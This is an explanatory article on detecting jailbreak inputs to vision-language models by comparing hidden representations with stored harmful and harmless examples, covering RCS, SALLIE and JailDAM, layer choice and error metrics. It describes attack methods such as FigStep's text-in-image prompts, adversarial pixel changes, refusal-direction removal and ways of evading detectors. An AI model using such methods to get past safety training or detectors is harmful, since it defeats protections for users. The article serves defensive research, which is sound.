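# Detecting jailbreak inputs to vision-language models by comparing hidden representations with reference examples

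## What is a jailbreak input to a vision-language model, and what does a detector have to work with?

A vision-language model is a language model that accepts images as well as text. Its developers usually train it to refuse some requests, such as those for help with fraud or making weapons. A jailbreak input is a prompt, an image or a combination of the two that someone constructs to get the model to answer such a request anyway. Some defences try to detect these inputs before the model produces any output. The detector takes vectors that the model computes while processing the input and compares them with stored vectors from inputs that people have already labelled harmless or harmful. If the new input's vectors are closer to those from harmful inputs, the detector flags it.

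Two detectors published in 2026 do this for text and images together. *Rethinking Jailbreak Detection of Large Vision Language Models with Representational Contrastive Scoring* (Hua, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents RCS, a framework that compares an input's distance from harmless examples with its distance from harmful ones. In *SALLIE*, Azov, Rivlin and Shtar (2026) find an input's closest stored examples at several depths of the model and calculate what share of them are harmful.

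### From an image to a vector that a detector can read

*FigStep* (Gong, Ran and colleagues, 2023) describes how a vision-language model is usually built. An image encoder turns the picture into a series of vectors. A connector, in some models just a single linear layer, maps those vectors into the space in which the language model represents words. The language model then receives the converted image vectors and the text as one sequence. This language model is usually an off-the-shelf one that its developers had already trained on text to refuse harmful requests.

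The model passes the sequence through a stack of layers. At every position, each layer computes a new vector from the vector already there and those at earlier positions. The vector at one position after one layer is called a hidden state. The text decoder of Gemma-3-4b-it, a small open-weight model from Google, has 34 layers, so an input that fills 1,000 positions produces 34,000 hidden states, each holding 2,560 numbers. Azov and colleagues also worked with Phi-3.5-vision-instruct (32 layers, 3,072 numbers) and SmolVLM2-2.2B-Instruct (24 layers, 2,048 numbers).

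RCS and SALLIE discard nearly all of them and keep only the last position. Each position can draw only on what came before it, so the final one alone can take in the complete input, image and text together. It is also the position from which the model computes the first piece of its answer. Hua and colleagues accordingly treat this last-token representation as the state of the model immediately before it responds. (Which layer to read it from is a question of its own, and the answer varies between models.)

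The detector needs the model's hidden states, which are available to whoever runs the model but normally not to customers using a commercial interface. It has no access to the model's answer, so it classifies an input by what it resembles and can't determine whether the attack would have worked. A blunt harmful request counts as harmful even if the model would have refused it without the detector. For example, Hua and colleagues trained their detectors on 1,000 harmful examples, 300 of which come from AdvBench, a collection of undisguised harmful requests.

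### How the attacks differ

The oldest type of attack uses only text and was first developed for language models. Examples include role-play scenarios, machine-optimised strings of characters, and conversations that escalate over many turns. These attacks can also work on a vision-language model because it contains a language model.

Images add more ways to jailbreak a model, partly because of how developers assemble these models. Gong and colleagues argue that the connector matches image vectors to words with similar meanings, while the refusal training covered only text. Their FigStep attack exploits this gap by putting harmful text in an image and pairing it with an innocent-looking written prompt. In their 2023 tests, it succeeded in 82.5% of attempts on average across six open models.

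In *MM-SafetyBench*, Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2023) studied images related to the subject of a harmful question. LLaVA-1.5, then a leading open model, still usually refused when the picture was unrelated, and attacks succeeded about 5% of the time for questions about illegal activity and 2% for hate speech. A related picture raised the rate considerably. The full benchmark tests generated pictures and lettering separately, and lettering raised the rate more. The smaller LLaVA-1.5 model complied with 5% of illegal-activity questions in text form, 23% with a generated picture and 79% with the key phrase written out as an image. These rates are for 2023 models and are a poor guide to current ones.

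An attacker with access to a model's internals can also compute small changes to an image's pixels that push the model towards a harmful answer. Pixel values vary continuously, which makes them easier to optimise than discrete words. *Jailbreak Attacks and Defenses against Multimodal Generative Models* (Liu, Cui and colleagues, 2024) classifies attacks by how much access the attacker has. A black-box attacker sees only inputs and outputs, a grey-box attacker can reach some of the internals, and a white-box attacker can reach all of them. FigStep and the related-image attack are both black-box, so an ordinary user could attempt either.

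Hua and colleagues also list attacks that use out-of-distribution images, which are unlike those that the model's safeguards were prepared for. One example is JOOD, by Jeong and colleagues (2025), which transforms a harmful input to make it look unfamiliar. Such attacks are difficult for a detector that relies on resemblance to past attacks.

A jailbreak is meant to get past the model's safety training, whereas a prompt injection is meant to override the instructions of the application in which the model runs, often through outside material the model reads, such as a web page or a screenshot. Gong and colleagues describe the text in the image and the user's prompt as competing for control in a prompt injection; in FigStep, the two work together. An injected instruction need not mention anything forbidden. An instruction to forward a file may be routine in one application and an attack in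 another, so the topic of the text is weak evidence of an attack. Azov and colleagues nevertheless group jailbreaks and prompt injections into one harmful class, while RCS addresses only jailbreaks.

Mixed inputs have remained a problem since the models of 2023. Shi, Lyu and colleagues (2026), who ran their *MME-Safety* benchmark on 17 models, describe safeguards built for one type of input as easy to bypass by combining types.

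### What the attack collections contain

Researchers take many of their harmful examples from a few public collections, and some of the contents are milder than the label suggests.

Gong and colleagues built the SafeBench dataset to test FigStep. The dataset has 500 questions, 50 on each of ten topics, and an image for each question. GPT-4 wrote the questions from the usage policies of OpenAI and Meta, and the researchers checked them by hand. Later papers often call the dataset FigStep.

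MM-SafetyBench has 1,680 questions in 13 scenarios. Each question comes with three images (a generated picture, the key phrase as lettering, and both combined), for a total of 5,040 question-image pairs. The scenarios include malware and fraud, but also legal opinion, financial advice and health consultation. Those last three contain 406 questions, about a quarter of the total. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the key phrases in these questions are typically not harmful, but included them because a model's answer might exceed its competence. The smaller LLaVA-1.5 model already complied with 79% to 92% of these questions in text form, so a jailbreak had few refusals to overcome. If a detector stores such questions as harmful examples, it may flag ordinary questions about investments or symptoms.

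JailbreakV-28K has 28,000 text-image pairs over 16 scenarios, making it more than five times the size of MM-SafetyBench. *JailBreakV* (2024), which introduced the dataset, describes it as a combination of text jailbreaks carried over from language models and image-based attacks. Hua and colleagues divide it into three attack types: transferred text jailbreaks, query-related images and FigStep. It therefore shares techniques with the other two collections. If a detector's reference set includes all of JailbreakV-28K, it already contains FigStep-style images, so a test on SafeBench uses new examples of a known attack type.

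High scores on these collections have also become less informative. *Evolving Contextual Safety in Multi-Modal Large Language Models via Inference-Time Self-Reflective Memory* (2026) reports that recent defences reduce attack success on MM-SafetyBench to nearly zero, and criticises existing benchmarks for leaving out the trade-off between safety and usefulness.

### Nearest neighbours on graph paper

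If a hidden state had only two numbers, each input would be a point on a graph. In this example, the reference set consists of four harmless inputs at (1,1), (1,2), (2,1) and (2,2), and four harmful ones at (6,5), (6,6), (7,5) and (7,6).

A new input is at (5,5). Its three nearest stored examples are 1, 1.4 and 2 units away and are all harmful, so a detector that checks the k nearest neighbours, with k = 3, flags the input. If the input were at (3,2), its three nearest neighbours would be harmless and the detector would not flag it.

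An input at (2,9) is far from every stored example. Its three nearest neighbours are harmful examples 5, 5.7 and 5.8 units away, and the nearest harmless example is 7 units away. A vote among the three neighbours is again unanimous for harmful, although the input resembles nothing in the reference set, because the vote counts the nearest neighbours however far away they are.

Real hidden states have thousands of coordinates, but the comparison works the same way. Azov and colleagues reduced hidden states to two dimensions with principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which the data vary most. Text and images occupied different regions. Attacks with images formed fairly compact groups, while text attacks overlapped more with harmless text. Hua and colleagues made similar plots for a LLaVA model, and harmful and harmless inputs overlapped substantially when all their datasets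 were included. The two axes of that plot capture only 22% of the variation, so points that overlap in the plot may be apart in the full space.

### Counting the errors

A detector gives each input a score and flags it if the score exceeds a threshold. Take an invented test with 200 harmful and 800 harmless inputs:

| | Flagged | Let through | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Harmful inputs | 180 | 20 | 200 |
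| Harmless inputs | 40 | 760 | 800 |

The false negative rate (FNR) is the share of harmful inputs that the detector misses, here 20 of 200, or 10%. Recall is the share it catches, the remaining 90%. The false positive rate (FPR) is the share of harmless inputs that it flags, here 40 of 800, or 5%. Precision is the share of flagged inputs that are harmful, here 180 of 220, or 82%. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, here 2 × 180 / (2 × 180 + 40 + 20), or 0.86.

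Precision and F1 depend on the proportion of harmful to harmless inputs. If there were 8,000 harmless inputs instead of 800 and the two error rates stayed the same, the detector would raise 400 false alarms. Precision would drop to 31% and F1 to 0.46. Hua and colleagues test on equal numbers of harmful and harmless inputs, and Azov and colleagues on about three harmful inputs for every two harmless ones. Ordinary traffic is mostly harmless, so precision would be much lower in use at the same error rates.

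The table applies to one threshold. A higher threshold would reduce false alarms but miss more attacks. AUROC summarises performance over all thresholds and is the probability that a randomly chosen harmful input scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. If two harmful inputs score 0.9 and 0.4 and two harmless ones score 0.6 and 0.1, the harmful input scores higher in three of the four possible pairs, so AUROC is 0.75. Random scoring gives 0.5 on average. A high AUROC means that harmful inputs usually score higher than harmless ones, but a detector still needs a threshold to be chosen.

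### New attacks and unfamiliar harmless inputs

A useful detector has to catch attack types that are missing from its reference set, without flagging harmless inputs from domains that are also missing. Hua and colleagues show that JailDAM, an earlier detector that learns what harmless inputs look like and flags departures from them, can do badly on unfamiliar harmless inputs. When they added such inputs to its test, including questions about medical images, JailDAM still caught 95% of the attacks, but its precision fell from 0.95 to 0.57. Adding harmless inputs lowers precision by itself, as the arithmetic above shows, so AUROC is better evidence because it does not depend on the ratio of harmful to harmless inputs. It fell from 0.91 to 0.71.

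On the graph paper, the input at (2,9) could be a harmless question about an X-ray or a new type of attack, and its distance from the stored examples would be the same either way. A detector that treats distance as a sign of harm will catch some new attacks but also block some unusual, harmless questions. Raising the threshold blocks fewer of those questions but lets more new attacks through. The detector can reduce both errors only if the backbone, the model whose hidden states it reads, places the X-ray question and the new attack in different regions.

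## Where in the model do harmful and harmless inputs separate?

Some layers of a model separate harmful from harmless inputs much better than others, so the choice of layer affects what a detector can catch.

Researchers first studied this separation in text-only models. In *How Alignment and Jailbreak Work*, Zhou, Yu and colleagues (2024) trained simple classifiers on intermediate hidden states and could tell malicious from normal inputs in the early layers. They concluded that models learn this distinction in pre-training and that safety training later connects it to refusal. In their account, the middle layers associate the input with an emotion, later layers turn a negative emotion into words of refusal, and a jailbreak disturbs that conversion. If they are right, an attack that avoids a refusal may still be detectable from the early hidden states.

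In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) computed the difference between the average hidden states of harmful and harmless instructions. When they removed this direction from the hidden states at every layer and position, chat models that had refused nearly all of 100 harmful instructions refused far fewer. Adding the direction made models refuse harmless instructions. This is stronger evidence than a classifier's accuracy because changing the hidden states changed the models' behavior.

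Refusal probably involves more than one direction in a model's hidden representations. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) examined 11 categories of refusal and found a different direction for each. The directions for safety refusals were closer to one another than to those for refusals of requests that are too vague or beyond the model's abilities. A nearest-neighbour detector doesn't need a single direction, because it can store examples from several separate regions.

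### From text to images

Several measurements suggest that harmful images do not separate from harmless ones in the same layers as text does, even though the connector places images in the language model's word space.

*Security Tensors as a Cross-Modal Bridge* (2025) compared pairs of harmless queries with harmless-malicious pairs in LLaMA-3.2-11B-Vision. In certain layers, the mixed pairs became less similar than the harmless pairs for text, but not for images. *Innocence in the Crossfire* (2025) plotted LLaVA's hidden states for image-only inputs and found that toxic and benign images hardly separated up to layer 21. *Contextual Image Attack* (2025) reports that in InternVL2.5-78B, separation grew with depth for text but stayed near zero at every layer for the image-text inputs it tested.

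*HiddenDetect* (Jiang, Gao et al., 2025) measured how closely the hidden state at each layer matches refusal words such as "sorry". The difference between unsafe and safe inputs grew in the middle layers and shrank towards the final ones. The refusal signal peaked in later layers for jailbreaks that included generated images than for text-only jailbreaks, and attacks succeeded more often when the peak was in a later layer.

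These results don't rule out detection from images, because an average similarity or a two-dimensional plot can miss a difference that a detector with thousands of labelled images would find. But the results do make it risky to assume that a layer chosen using text will also work for images.

### How RCS chooses a layer

Hua and colleagues choose the layer using SGXSTest, a set of 100 pairs of text prompts. Each pair contains a harmful and a harmless prompt with almost identical wording. For example, one harmless prompt asks how to snipe the best deals on Shopee, an online marketplace, and its harmful counterpart asks how to snipe someone there. Because topic and style hardly change within a pair, any distance between the two classes should come mainly from the difference in harm.

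They run the prompts through the backbone, take the last-token representation after each layer, and calculate three measures of separation:

- **Margin.** A linear support vector machine (SVM) finds a flat boundary between the classes with the widest possible strip around it, tolerating a few points on the wrong side. If w is the vector of weights that defines the boundary, the width of the strip is γ = 2 / ‖w‖.
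- **Silhouette score.** For each prompt, a is the mean distance to the other prompts in its class and b is the mean distance to those in the other class. The score is s = (b − a) / max(a, b), averaged over all prompts. It approaches 1 when the classes are compact and far apart, and it is negative when prompts tend to lie closer to the other class.
- **Between-class to within-class ratio.** R = D / [(d₁ + d₂) / 2], where D is the distance between the centres of the two classes and d₁ and d₂ are their spreads. The main text of the paper defines spread as the mean distance to the centre, while the appendix uses the mean distance between pairs of points, which gives a smaller ratio.

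In the graph-paper example, the eight stored points form two groups, with harmless points around (1.5, 1.5) and harmful ones around (6.5, 5.5). The strip between the two groups is 5 units wide. The harmless point at (2,2) has a silhouette score of 0.80. R is 9.1 under the main text's definition and 5.6 under the appendix's.

The three measures have different scales, so Hua and colleagues subtract each measure's median over all layers and divide by its interquartile range, the distance between the 25th and 75th percentiles. They convert each result, z, to a number between 0 and 1 with the formula 1 / (1 + e^(−2z)), then average the three numbers. A layer at the median on all three measures scores 0.5. The score therefore ranks layers within one model, and a high score doesn't show that the classes are far apart in absolute terms.

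The margin is the weakest of the three measures. With 200 prompts and 4,096 coordinates, a flat boundary that separates the classes almost always exists, so only the width of the gap between them is informative. The formula does not correct for the scale of the hidden states, so a layer with larger values could score higher without separating the classes any better.

In LLaVA-v1.6-Vicuna-7B, which has 32 layers numbered from 0, layers 16, 15 and 14 had the highest separation scores. In Qwen2.5-VL-7B, which has 28, the top three were layers 20 to 22. To check the method, Hua and colleagues ran their detectors at every layer of both models and found a correlation above 0.8 between separation score and detection performance. KCD, the nearest-neighbour version of RCS, performed similarly at each model's top three layers, with an average AUROC between 0.964 and 0.977 for LLaVA and between 0.961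 and 0.963 for Qwen.

A developer may not have carefully paired prompts, so they also repeated the selection with four other sets of data:

| Data used to score the layers | Rank correlation with the SGXSTest scores | Top three layers |
|---|---:|---|
| SGXSTest | – | 16, 15, 14 |
| XSTest, another hand-made safety test | 0.95 | 18, 16, 17 |
| The detector's own training data | 0.83 | 17, 18, 16 |
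| Random harmless and harmful prompts | 0.83 | 20, 17, 19 |
| Harmful prompts matched with similar harmless ones by a separate text model | 0.64 | 17, 16, 20 |

All four alternatives selected layers within a few steps of the original choice, so unpaired data seem good enough to find the right region in this model. But the agreement is looser than it may look, because layer 20 ranked first with random prompts, and Hua and colleagues themselves place layers 20 to 31 among those that may discard safety-relevant information.

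Only the detector's own training data included images, and that data isn't a clean test of where harmful images separate from harmless ones, because about 55% of the harmful examples contained an image, compared with 22% of the harmless ones. The separation score therefore partly measures the distance between images and text.

### The layers SALLIE chose

SALLIE averages its scores over a range of layers. Azov and colleagues tried seven ranges, such as the first half or the last quarter, with different numbers of neighbours and amounts of dimension reduction. For each backbone and type of input, they kept the combination that missed the fewest attacks on validation data while flagging at most 0.1% of harmless inputs.

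| Backbone | Number of layers | Range for text | Range for images |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Gemma-3-4b-it | 34 | 0–16 | 17–33 |
| Phi-3.5-vision-instruct | 32 | 0–15 | 8–15 |
| SmolVLM2-2.2B-Instruct | 24 | 12–23 | 18–23 |

In Gemma-3, the two ranges share no layers. In SmolVLM2, the range for images is the last quarter of the model, where the usual explanation predicts poor separation. Hua and colleagues adopt this explanation, which holds that early layers represent simple features and the last layers specialise in predicting the next word, so the middle layers should represent harmful intent best.

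Given this comparison, "middle layers" doesn't hold as a general rule. It already fit RCS only loosely, since layers 14 to 16 are about halfway through LLaVA but layers 20 to 22 are roughly three-quarters of the way through Qwen. Developers would do better to test their own backbone's layers with labelled examples of both text and images.

SALLIE's layer ranges are also too coarse to disprove a claim about individual layers. A range of 0 to 16 can perform best because layers 10 to 16 are very good, even if layer 0 is useless. The two papers selected layers from different backbone models, so the disagreement could come from the models, the methods or the data.

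Some of the selected layer ranges were not the best on the test data. Azov and colleagues also looked for one configuration that worked for both Gemma-3 and Phi-3.5, which for images used the last three-quarters of the layers. With the threshold adjusted for each backbone, this broad range gave an F1 of 0.99 on Phi-3.5 images, compared with 0.96 for layers 8 to 15, the range selected for that model. On Gemma-3 images the broad range did worse, at 0.71 against 0.83. The configurations also differed in dimension reduction, so the choice of layers may not explain the whole difference.

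PIShield, a detector that fits a linear classifier at a single layer, is a more extreme case. Azov and colleagues used their validation data to choose the layer and ended up with layer 1, where the detector flagged practically every harmless input in the test set. A layer can separate one set of attacks from one set of harmless inputs without containing a signal of harm that carries over to other sets.

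### The last position or an average over all positions

RCS and SALLIE use only the hidden state at the last position. The main alternative is mean pooling, which averages the hidden states over all positions in the input.

Hua and colleagues tested KCD on LLaVA using hidden representations from different token positions. At layer 16, its AUROC was 0.977 with the last position, 0.908 with the average of the last five, and 0.727 with the average of all positions. They conclude that only a few positions contain the safety signal and that averaging dilutes it.

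Azov and colleagues found the same in three of four comparisons:

| Backbone and input | F1, last position | F1, mean pooling | FPR, last position | FPR, mean pooling |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Gemma-3, text | 0.850 | 0.719 | 6.0% | 85.7% |
| Gemma-3, images | 0.829 | 0.857 | 0.0% | 1.7% |
| Phi-3.5, text | 0.792 | 0.717 | 0.5% | 83.0% |
| Phi-3.5, images | 0.963 | 0.875 | 10.7% | 40.0% |

For text, mean pooling is unusable. Its F1 scores of about 0.72 are lower than the 0.75 a detector would get by flagging every text, since the test contained 913 harmful and 600 harmless texts.

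Gemma-3 images are the exception. Mean pooling raises F1 only slightly on them, but it greatly changes which attacks the detector catches. The test included 140 prompt injections from a collection called Astra, which Azov and colleagues had turned into images of text. SALLIE missed all 140 with the last position, but only 24% with mean pooling. However, mean pooling missed more of the other 506 image attacks, about 120 compared with 49 for the last position, as calculated from the overall miss rates. The average over all positions therefore contains information about some attacks that the last position lacks, at least in the layers used here, and a detector that combined the two might catch more.

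The last position is also questionable in theory. *Minionese* (2026) summarises experiments by Zhao and colleagues (2025), who found a direction for harmfulness at the user's instruction and a separate direction for refusal at the position after it. A jailbreak could suppress the refusal while the model still represented the input as harmful. Hua and colleagues chose the last position because they expected refusal and compliance to differ most clearly there, but a successful jailbreak removes that difference. A detector might therefore do better with an earlier position. The best position may also vary between models. To measure refusal, *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* (2026) used the last position in Qwen3-8B but the fifth from the end in Llama-3.1-8B. Neither RCS nor SALLIE includes a test of a single earlier position.

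### Plots of the representation space

In Azov and colleagues' two-dimensional plots for all three backbones, text and images were separated, and image attacks stood out more clearly than text attacks. This separation fits how SALLIE works, since an image's nearest neighbours should mostly be other images even though the reference set contains both text and images. Azov and colleagues caution that the plots do not show that one flat boundary could separate all harmful inputs from all harmless ones.

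The comparison between text and images is not entirely fair to text, because each plot uses the midpoint of the layer range chosen for images. In Gemma-3 that is layer 25, well outside layers 0 to 16, which worked best for text. Text attacks may stand out more clearly in those earlier layers.

In Hua and colleagues' plots of representations at layer 16 of LLaVA, text and images were less clearly divided, and harmless text instructions overlapped with FigStep attacks. The overlap between harmful and harmless inputs also depended on the choice of datasets. One set of harmless image questions separated clearly from the attacks when it was plotted without the other harmless data.

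FigStep images consist of lettering, whereas many harmless test images come from collections of questions about photographs or charts. A compact group of attacks could therefore reflect the images' shared look as much as their harmful intent. SGXSTest avoids this problem for text by pairing nearly identical harmful and harmless prompts, but it has no images.

An experiment in *Compositional Unalignment* (2026) could provide a comparable control for images. It uses 167 image-prompt pairs in which the image and the prompt are each harmless alone but harmful together. It also replaces the image, the prompt or both with a benign version, which gives four combinations, only one of them harmful. The experiment covers layers 14 to 27 of Qwen2.5-VL-7B and never splits the versions of an item between training and test data.

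Even with this design, a detector could score well by recognising the original image or the original prompt alone. Suppose the image shifts the hidden state by τ, the prompt shifts it by ρ, and combining them adds a further shift ξ. If the three harmless combinations count equally, the average difference between harmful and harmless inputs is ⅔(τ + ρ) + ξ, and only ξ is specific to the harmful combination.

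## Is it enough to measure how far an input lies from harmless examples?

The simplest detector of this kind stores only harmless examples and flags a new input if it lies too far from them. This approach, called one-class detection, appeals to developers because attacks keep changing and labelled attacks are scarce, whereas any application in use produces plenty of ordinary inputs. A detector built without attack examples also can't be biased toward the attack types its developer happened to collect.

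How well this distance identifies jailbreaks depends heavily on where the harmless test inputs come from. One-class detectors have scored almost perfectly when those inputs came from the same collection as the stored examples. JailDAM is the only one that researchers have tested on harmless inputs from other collections, and it did much worse on that test.

### Two ways to measure the distance

Both common measures are standard in research on out-of-distribution detection, which tries to recognise inputs unlike the data that a model was trained on. Sun, Ming and colleagues (2022), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors*, use the distance to the k-th nearest stored example. If z is the new input's vector, scaled to length 1, and z₍ₖ₎ is its k-th nearest neighbour among the harmless examples, the score is

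s(z) = ‖z − z₍ₖ₎‖

In the graph-paper example, the harmless points are at (1,1), (1,2), (2,1) and (2,2). With k = 3 and without scaling, the input at (3,2) scores 2, the input at (5,5) scores 5 and the input at (2,9) scores 8. The input at (5,5) lies right beside the harmful examples, but any threshold low enough to catch it also flags (2,9), which may be the harmless X-ray question.

The alternative is the Mahalanobis distance, which Lee and colleagues (2018) used in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*. It describes the stored examples as a Gaussian cluster with a mean μ and a covariance matrix Σ, which records how much the coordinates vary and how they vary together:

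D(z) = √[(z − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ)]

Mahalanobis distance measures how far a point lies from the mean, relative to the normal variation in each direction. Suppose the harmless examples have a standard deviation of 3 along one axis and 1 along the other, with no correlation between them. A point 3 units from the mean scores 1 if it lies along the first axis and 3 if it lies along the second.

The formula needs an invertible covariance matrix, but the matrix can't be inverted when there are fewer examples than coordinates. A hidden state of LLaVA has 4,096 coordinates, for instance, while a set of 414 examples can vary in at most 413 directions. Developers therefore regularise the matrix, typically by adding a little variance in every direction. This makes the score very sensitive to differences in the 3,683 or more directions in which the harmless examples didn't vary. A new type of attack may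 well differ from the examples in some of those directions, but a harmless image from an unfamiliar source may too.

### How JailDAM works

In *JailDAM*, Nian, Zhu and colleagues (2025) built a one-class detector for models whose hidden states are unavailable, such as those behind a commercial interface. It encodes the input with CLIP, a separate pair of encoders that gives similar vectors to an image and a matching text.

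JailDAM starts from a written policy on harmful content. GPT-4o, a language model from OpenAI, generates about 40 short concepts for each category of the policy. For privacy violations, these include "unauthorized access" and "phishing attempts". CLIP converts the concepts into vectors, which form the detector's memory.

For each new input, JailDAM compares the text and the image separately with every vector in the memory. If E is the CLIP vector of the text or image, P is the matrix of memory vectors and d is the number of coordinates, the comparison is

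Z = softmax(E · Pᵀ / √d)

The softmax function turns the similarities into positive shares that add up to 1. JailDAM joins the shares for text and image into one list and passes it to an autoencoder, a small network that compresses the list into fewer numbers and then reconstructs an approximation of it. Nian and colleagues train the autoencoder on harmless inputs only, so it should reconstruct lists from such inputs well and unfamiliar lists badly. JailDAM flags an input when the reconstruction error exceeds a threshold.

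This makes JailDAM a one-class detector even though its memory consists of harmful concepts. The error it uses to flag inputs measures how unusual the pattern of shares is, not how close the input is to any of the concepts. The shares have to add up to 1 even if the input resembles none of the concepts. An X-ray can produce an unusual pattern without having anything to do with fraud or weapons.

JailDAM also changes its memory while it is running. It takes the K memory vectors most similar to the new input S, forms their weighted sum and subtracts it from the input:

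R = S − Σ wᵢPᵢ

The remainder R is what the existing memory does not explain, and it replaces the memory vector that the detector has used least. The paper is inconsistent about when this happens. In the formula, it happens when the largest share is above a threshold, but in the overview figure, it happens when similarity to the memory is low. Neither version checks whether the input is harmful, so an unusual harmless input could also enter the memory.

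### JailDAM's own results

Nian and colleagues took attacks from MM-SafetyBench, FigStep and JailBreakV-28K, and harmless inputs from MM-Vet, a collection of varied questions about images. JailDAM reached an overall AUROC of 0.955. The next best detector, GradSafe, scored 0.851. GradSafe compares gradients, which describe how the model's parameters would have to change to produce a given answer.

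They also measured how much the memory updates contributed:

| Attack collection | AUROC without updates | AUROC with updates |
|---|---:|---:|
| MM-SafetyBench | 0.904 | 0.947 |
| FigStep | 0.838 | 0.945 |
| JailBreakV-28K | 0.853 | 0.873 |

The updates helped on all three, but the size of the benefit is uncertain. In the paper's main results, the complete system scores 0.961 on FigStep and 0.947 on JailBreakV-28K. These figures differ from the last column, and the paper does not explain why. The test set was also unusual for a detector that learns from the inputs it receives, because 528 of the 746 inputs were attacks. In ordinary traffic, many more of the updates could come from harmless inputs.

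AUROC rose sharply as the number of concepts per category increased from 5 to 15, stayed about level up to 40, and declined slightly towards 100.

The detector can protect a model whose internals are inaccessible. In a version called JailDAM-D, a flagged input goes to the model with an added instruction to refuse. When used with GPT-4o mini, JailDAM-D had an F1 score between 0.98 and 1.00 on the three attack collections, compared with 0.65 to 0.91 for the model alone. Nian and colleagues conclude from its high precision that it rarely blocks harmless requests. But the harmless requests again came from MM-Vet, so the result is weak evidence about other kinds of harmless requests.

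### Plain distances do even better on the same test

Hua and colleagues ran the two distance measures on JailDAM's test. They stored 414 harmless examples, 80% of a collection called MM-Vet-v2, and used the other 20% as harmless test inputs. The attacks came from the same three collections as before. The researchers used no harmful reference examples and no learned projection, because they considered the dataset too small to train one.

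The vectors came from layer 16 of LLaVA and, for comparison, from FLAVA, a separate model that produces a joint representation of images and text.

| Detector | Source of the vectors | Overall AUROC |
|---|---|---:|
| Mahalanobis distance | LLaVA, layer 16 | 0.994 |
| Mahalanobis distance | FLAVA | 0.977 |
| 3-nearest-neighbour distance | LLaVA, layer 16 | 0.964 |
| JailDAM | CLIP | 0.955 |
| 3-nearest-neighbour distance | FLAVA | 0.887 |

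The Mahalanobis distance therefore outperformed JailDAM, even though it uses neither a memory nor an autoencoder. Hua and colleagues argue from this result that a test with a single harmless collection is too easy, and that LLaVA's hidden states contain information that clearly distinguishes safe inputs from unsafe ones.

All the harmless inputs came from MM-Vet-v2 and none of the attacks did, so a detector could get a perfect score just by recognising MM-Vet-v2. The FLAVA results suggest that something like this happened. FLAVA is not the model under attack, and its vectors don't reflect that model's refusal training, yet the Mahalanobis distance still reached 0.977 with them. On the more varied benchmark that Hua and colleagues built for RCS, a logistic regression classifier trained on FLAVA vectors reached only 0.617, even with harmful examples to learn from. The methods differ, so the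 comparison isn't exact, but FLAVA's vectors seem to distinguish datasets much better than they distinguish harmful inputs from harmless ones.

LLaVA's hidden states may still contain a strong safety signal, but this test can't distinguish it from differences in subject, image style and wording between the collections.

### What happened with medical images

In the medical-image experiment mentioned earlier, Hua and colleagues trained JailDAM's autoencoder on part of MM-Vet and tested it twice without retraining. The first test used the original set-up, with harmless inputs from the rest of MM-Vet and attacks from MM-SafetyBench. The second test also included questions about medical images from VQA-RAD and text-only instructions from Alpaca, a collection of everyday requests to a language model.

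| Measure | MM-Vet only | With unfamiliar harmless inputs |
|---|---:|---:|
| AUROC | 0.913 | 0.706 |
| Precision | 0.949 | 0.569 |
| Recall | 0.976 | 0.945 |

(The AUROC of 0.913 comes from MM-SafetyBench alone, which is why it is lower than JailDAM's overall score of 0.955.)

The mean reconstruction error was 0.099 for the familiar harmless inputs, 0.158 for the attacks and 0.166 for the medical questions, so the average medical question looked slightly more suspicious than the average attack. Raising the threshold couldn't solve this, because the detector would start missing attacks at least as fast as it stopped flagging medical questions.

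By contrast, errors stayed low on the text-only instructions, which Hua and colleagues attribute to the instructions being simpler. So an unfamiliar source doesn't always lead to false alarms, and a developer can't easily predict which sources will. A hospital using this detector would have had to test it on medical questions to find out whether they caused false alarms.

Hua and colleagues ran this test on JailDAM but not on the plain distances. The Mahalanobis distance in LLaVA's layer 16 also measures how far an input lies from MM-Vet-v2, so it could fail in the same way, but nobody has shown by how much. The backbone might place medical questions nearer to other harmless questions than CLIP does.

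### Adding a second autoencoder

Hua and colleagues next modified JailDAM but kept its basic design. Their version, JailDAM-RCS, trains one autoencoder to reconstruct harmless inputs and another to reconstruct harmful ones, then scores each input by the difference between the two errors. A medical image that both autoencoders reconstruct badly is no longer necessarily classified as harmful, because the errors largely cancel out.

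On the RCS benchmark, the change had these effects:

| Measure | JailDAM | JailDAM-RCS |
|---|---:|---:|
| AUROC | 0.789 | 0.915 |
| Attacks caught | 70.6% | 93.4% |
| False positive rate | 27.1% | 24.4% |

This is good evidence that harmful examples help, because the type of detector and the CLIP encoder stayed the same. It's weaker evidence for Hua and colleagues' explanation. They criticise one-class detection mainly for flagging unfamiliar harmless inputs, yet the false positive rate fell by less than 3 percentage points and almost all of the improvement came from catching more attacks. Each detector had its own threshold, so a stricter threshold for JailDAM-RCS could reduce false alarms but lose some of those extra detections. At the reported thresholds, JailDAM-RCS still flagged about a quarter of harmless inputs.

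KCD and MCD, the two detectors in RCS, apply the same subtraction to distances in the backbone's own hidden states.

### Unfamiliar is not the same as harmful

More generally, Li and colleagues (2025) argue in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* that a large distance in a model's feature space does not show that an input comes from a different distribution. A network learns features useful for its own task, and those features may ignore an important difference or exaggerate a trivial one.

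Even if the distance identified new kinds of input perfectly, that would not be enough to detect jailbreaks, because most new kinds of input are harmless. For example, people may start using a model for radiology, a new language or a new type of chart.

Bayes' rule makes the missing information explicit. For an input x, the odds that it is harmful are

P(harmful | x) / P(harmless | x) = [p(x | harmful) / p(x | harmless)] × [P(harmful) / P(harmless)]

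A one-class detector estimates only p(x | harmless), which is how common an input like x is among harmless inputs. Suppose X-ray questions make up 1 in 1,000 harmless inputs and 1 in 100,000 harmful ones. The detector gives them a high anomaly score because they are rare among harmless inputs. But they are 100 times rarer among harmful inputs, so an X-ray question is evidence that the input is harmless.

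One-class detection works without p(x | harmful) only if harmful inputs are about equally likely to appear anywhere in the space. In that case, the inputs least likely to occur among harmless ones are the most suspicious. But actual attacks cluster, since FigStep images all consist of lettering and many role-play prompts use similar wording, and a detector with no harmful examples can't use those clusters.

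The same gap also causes the opposite error, because an attack that closely resembles ordinary inputs gets a low score, however harmful it is. An attacker who knows how the detector works can therefore try to evade it by making the request look as ordinary as possible.

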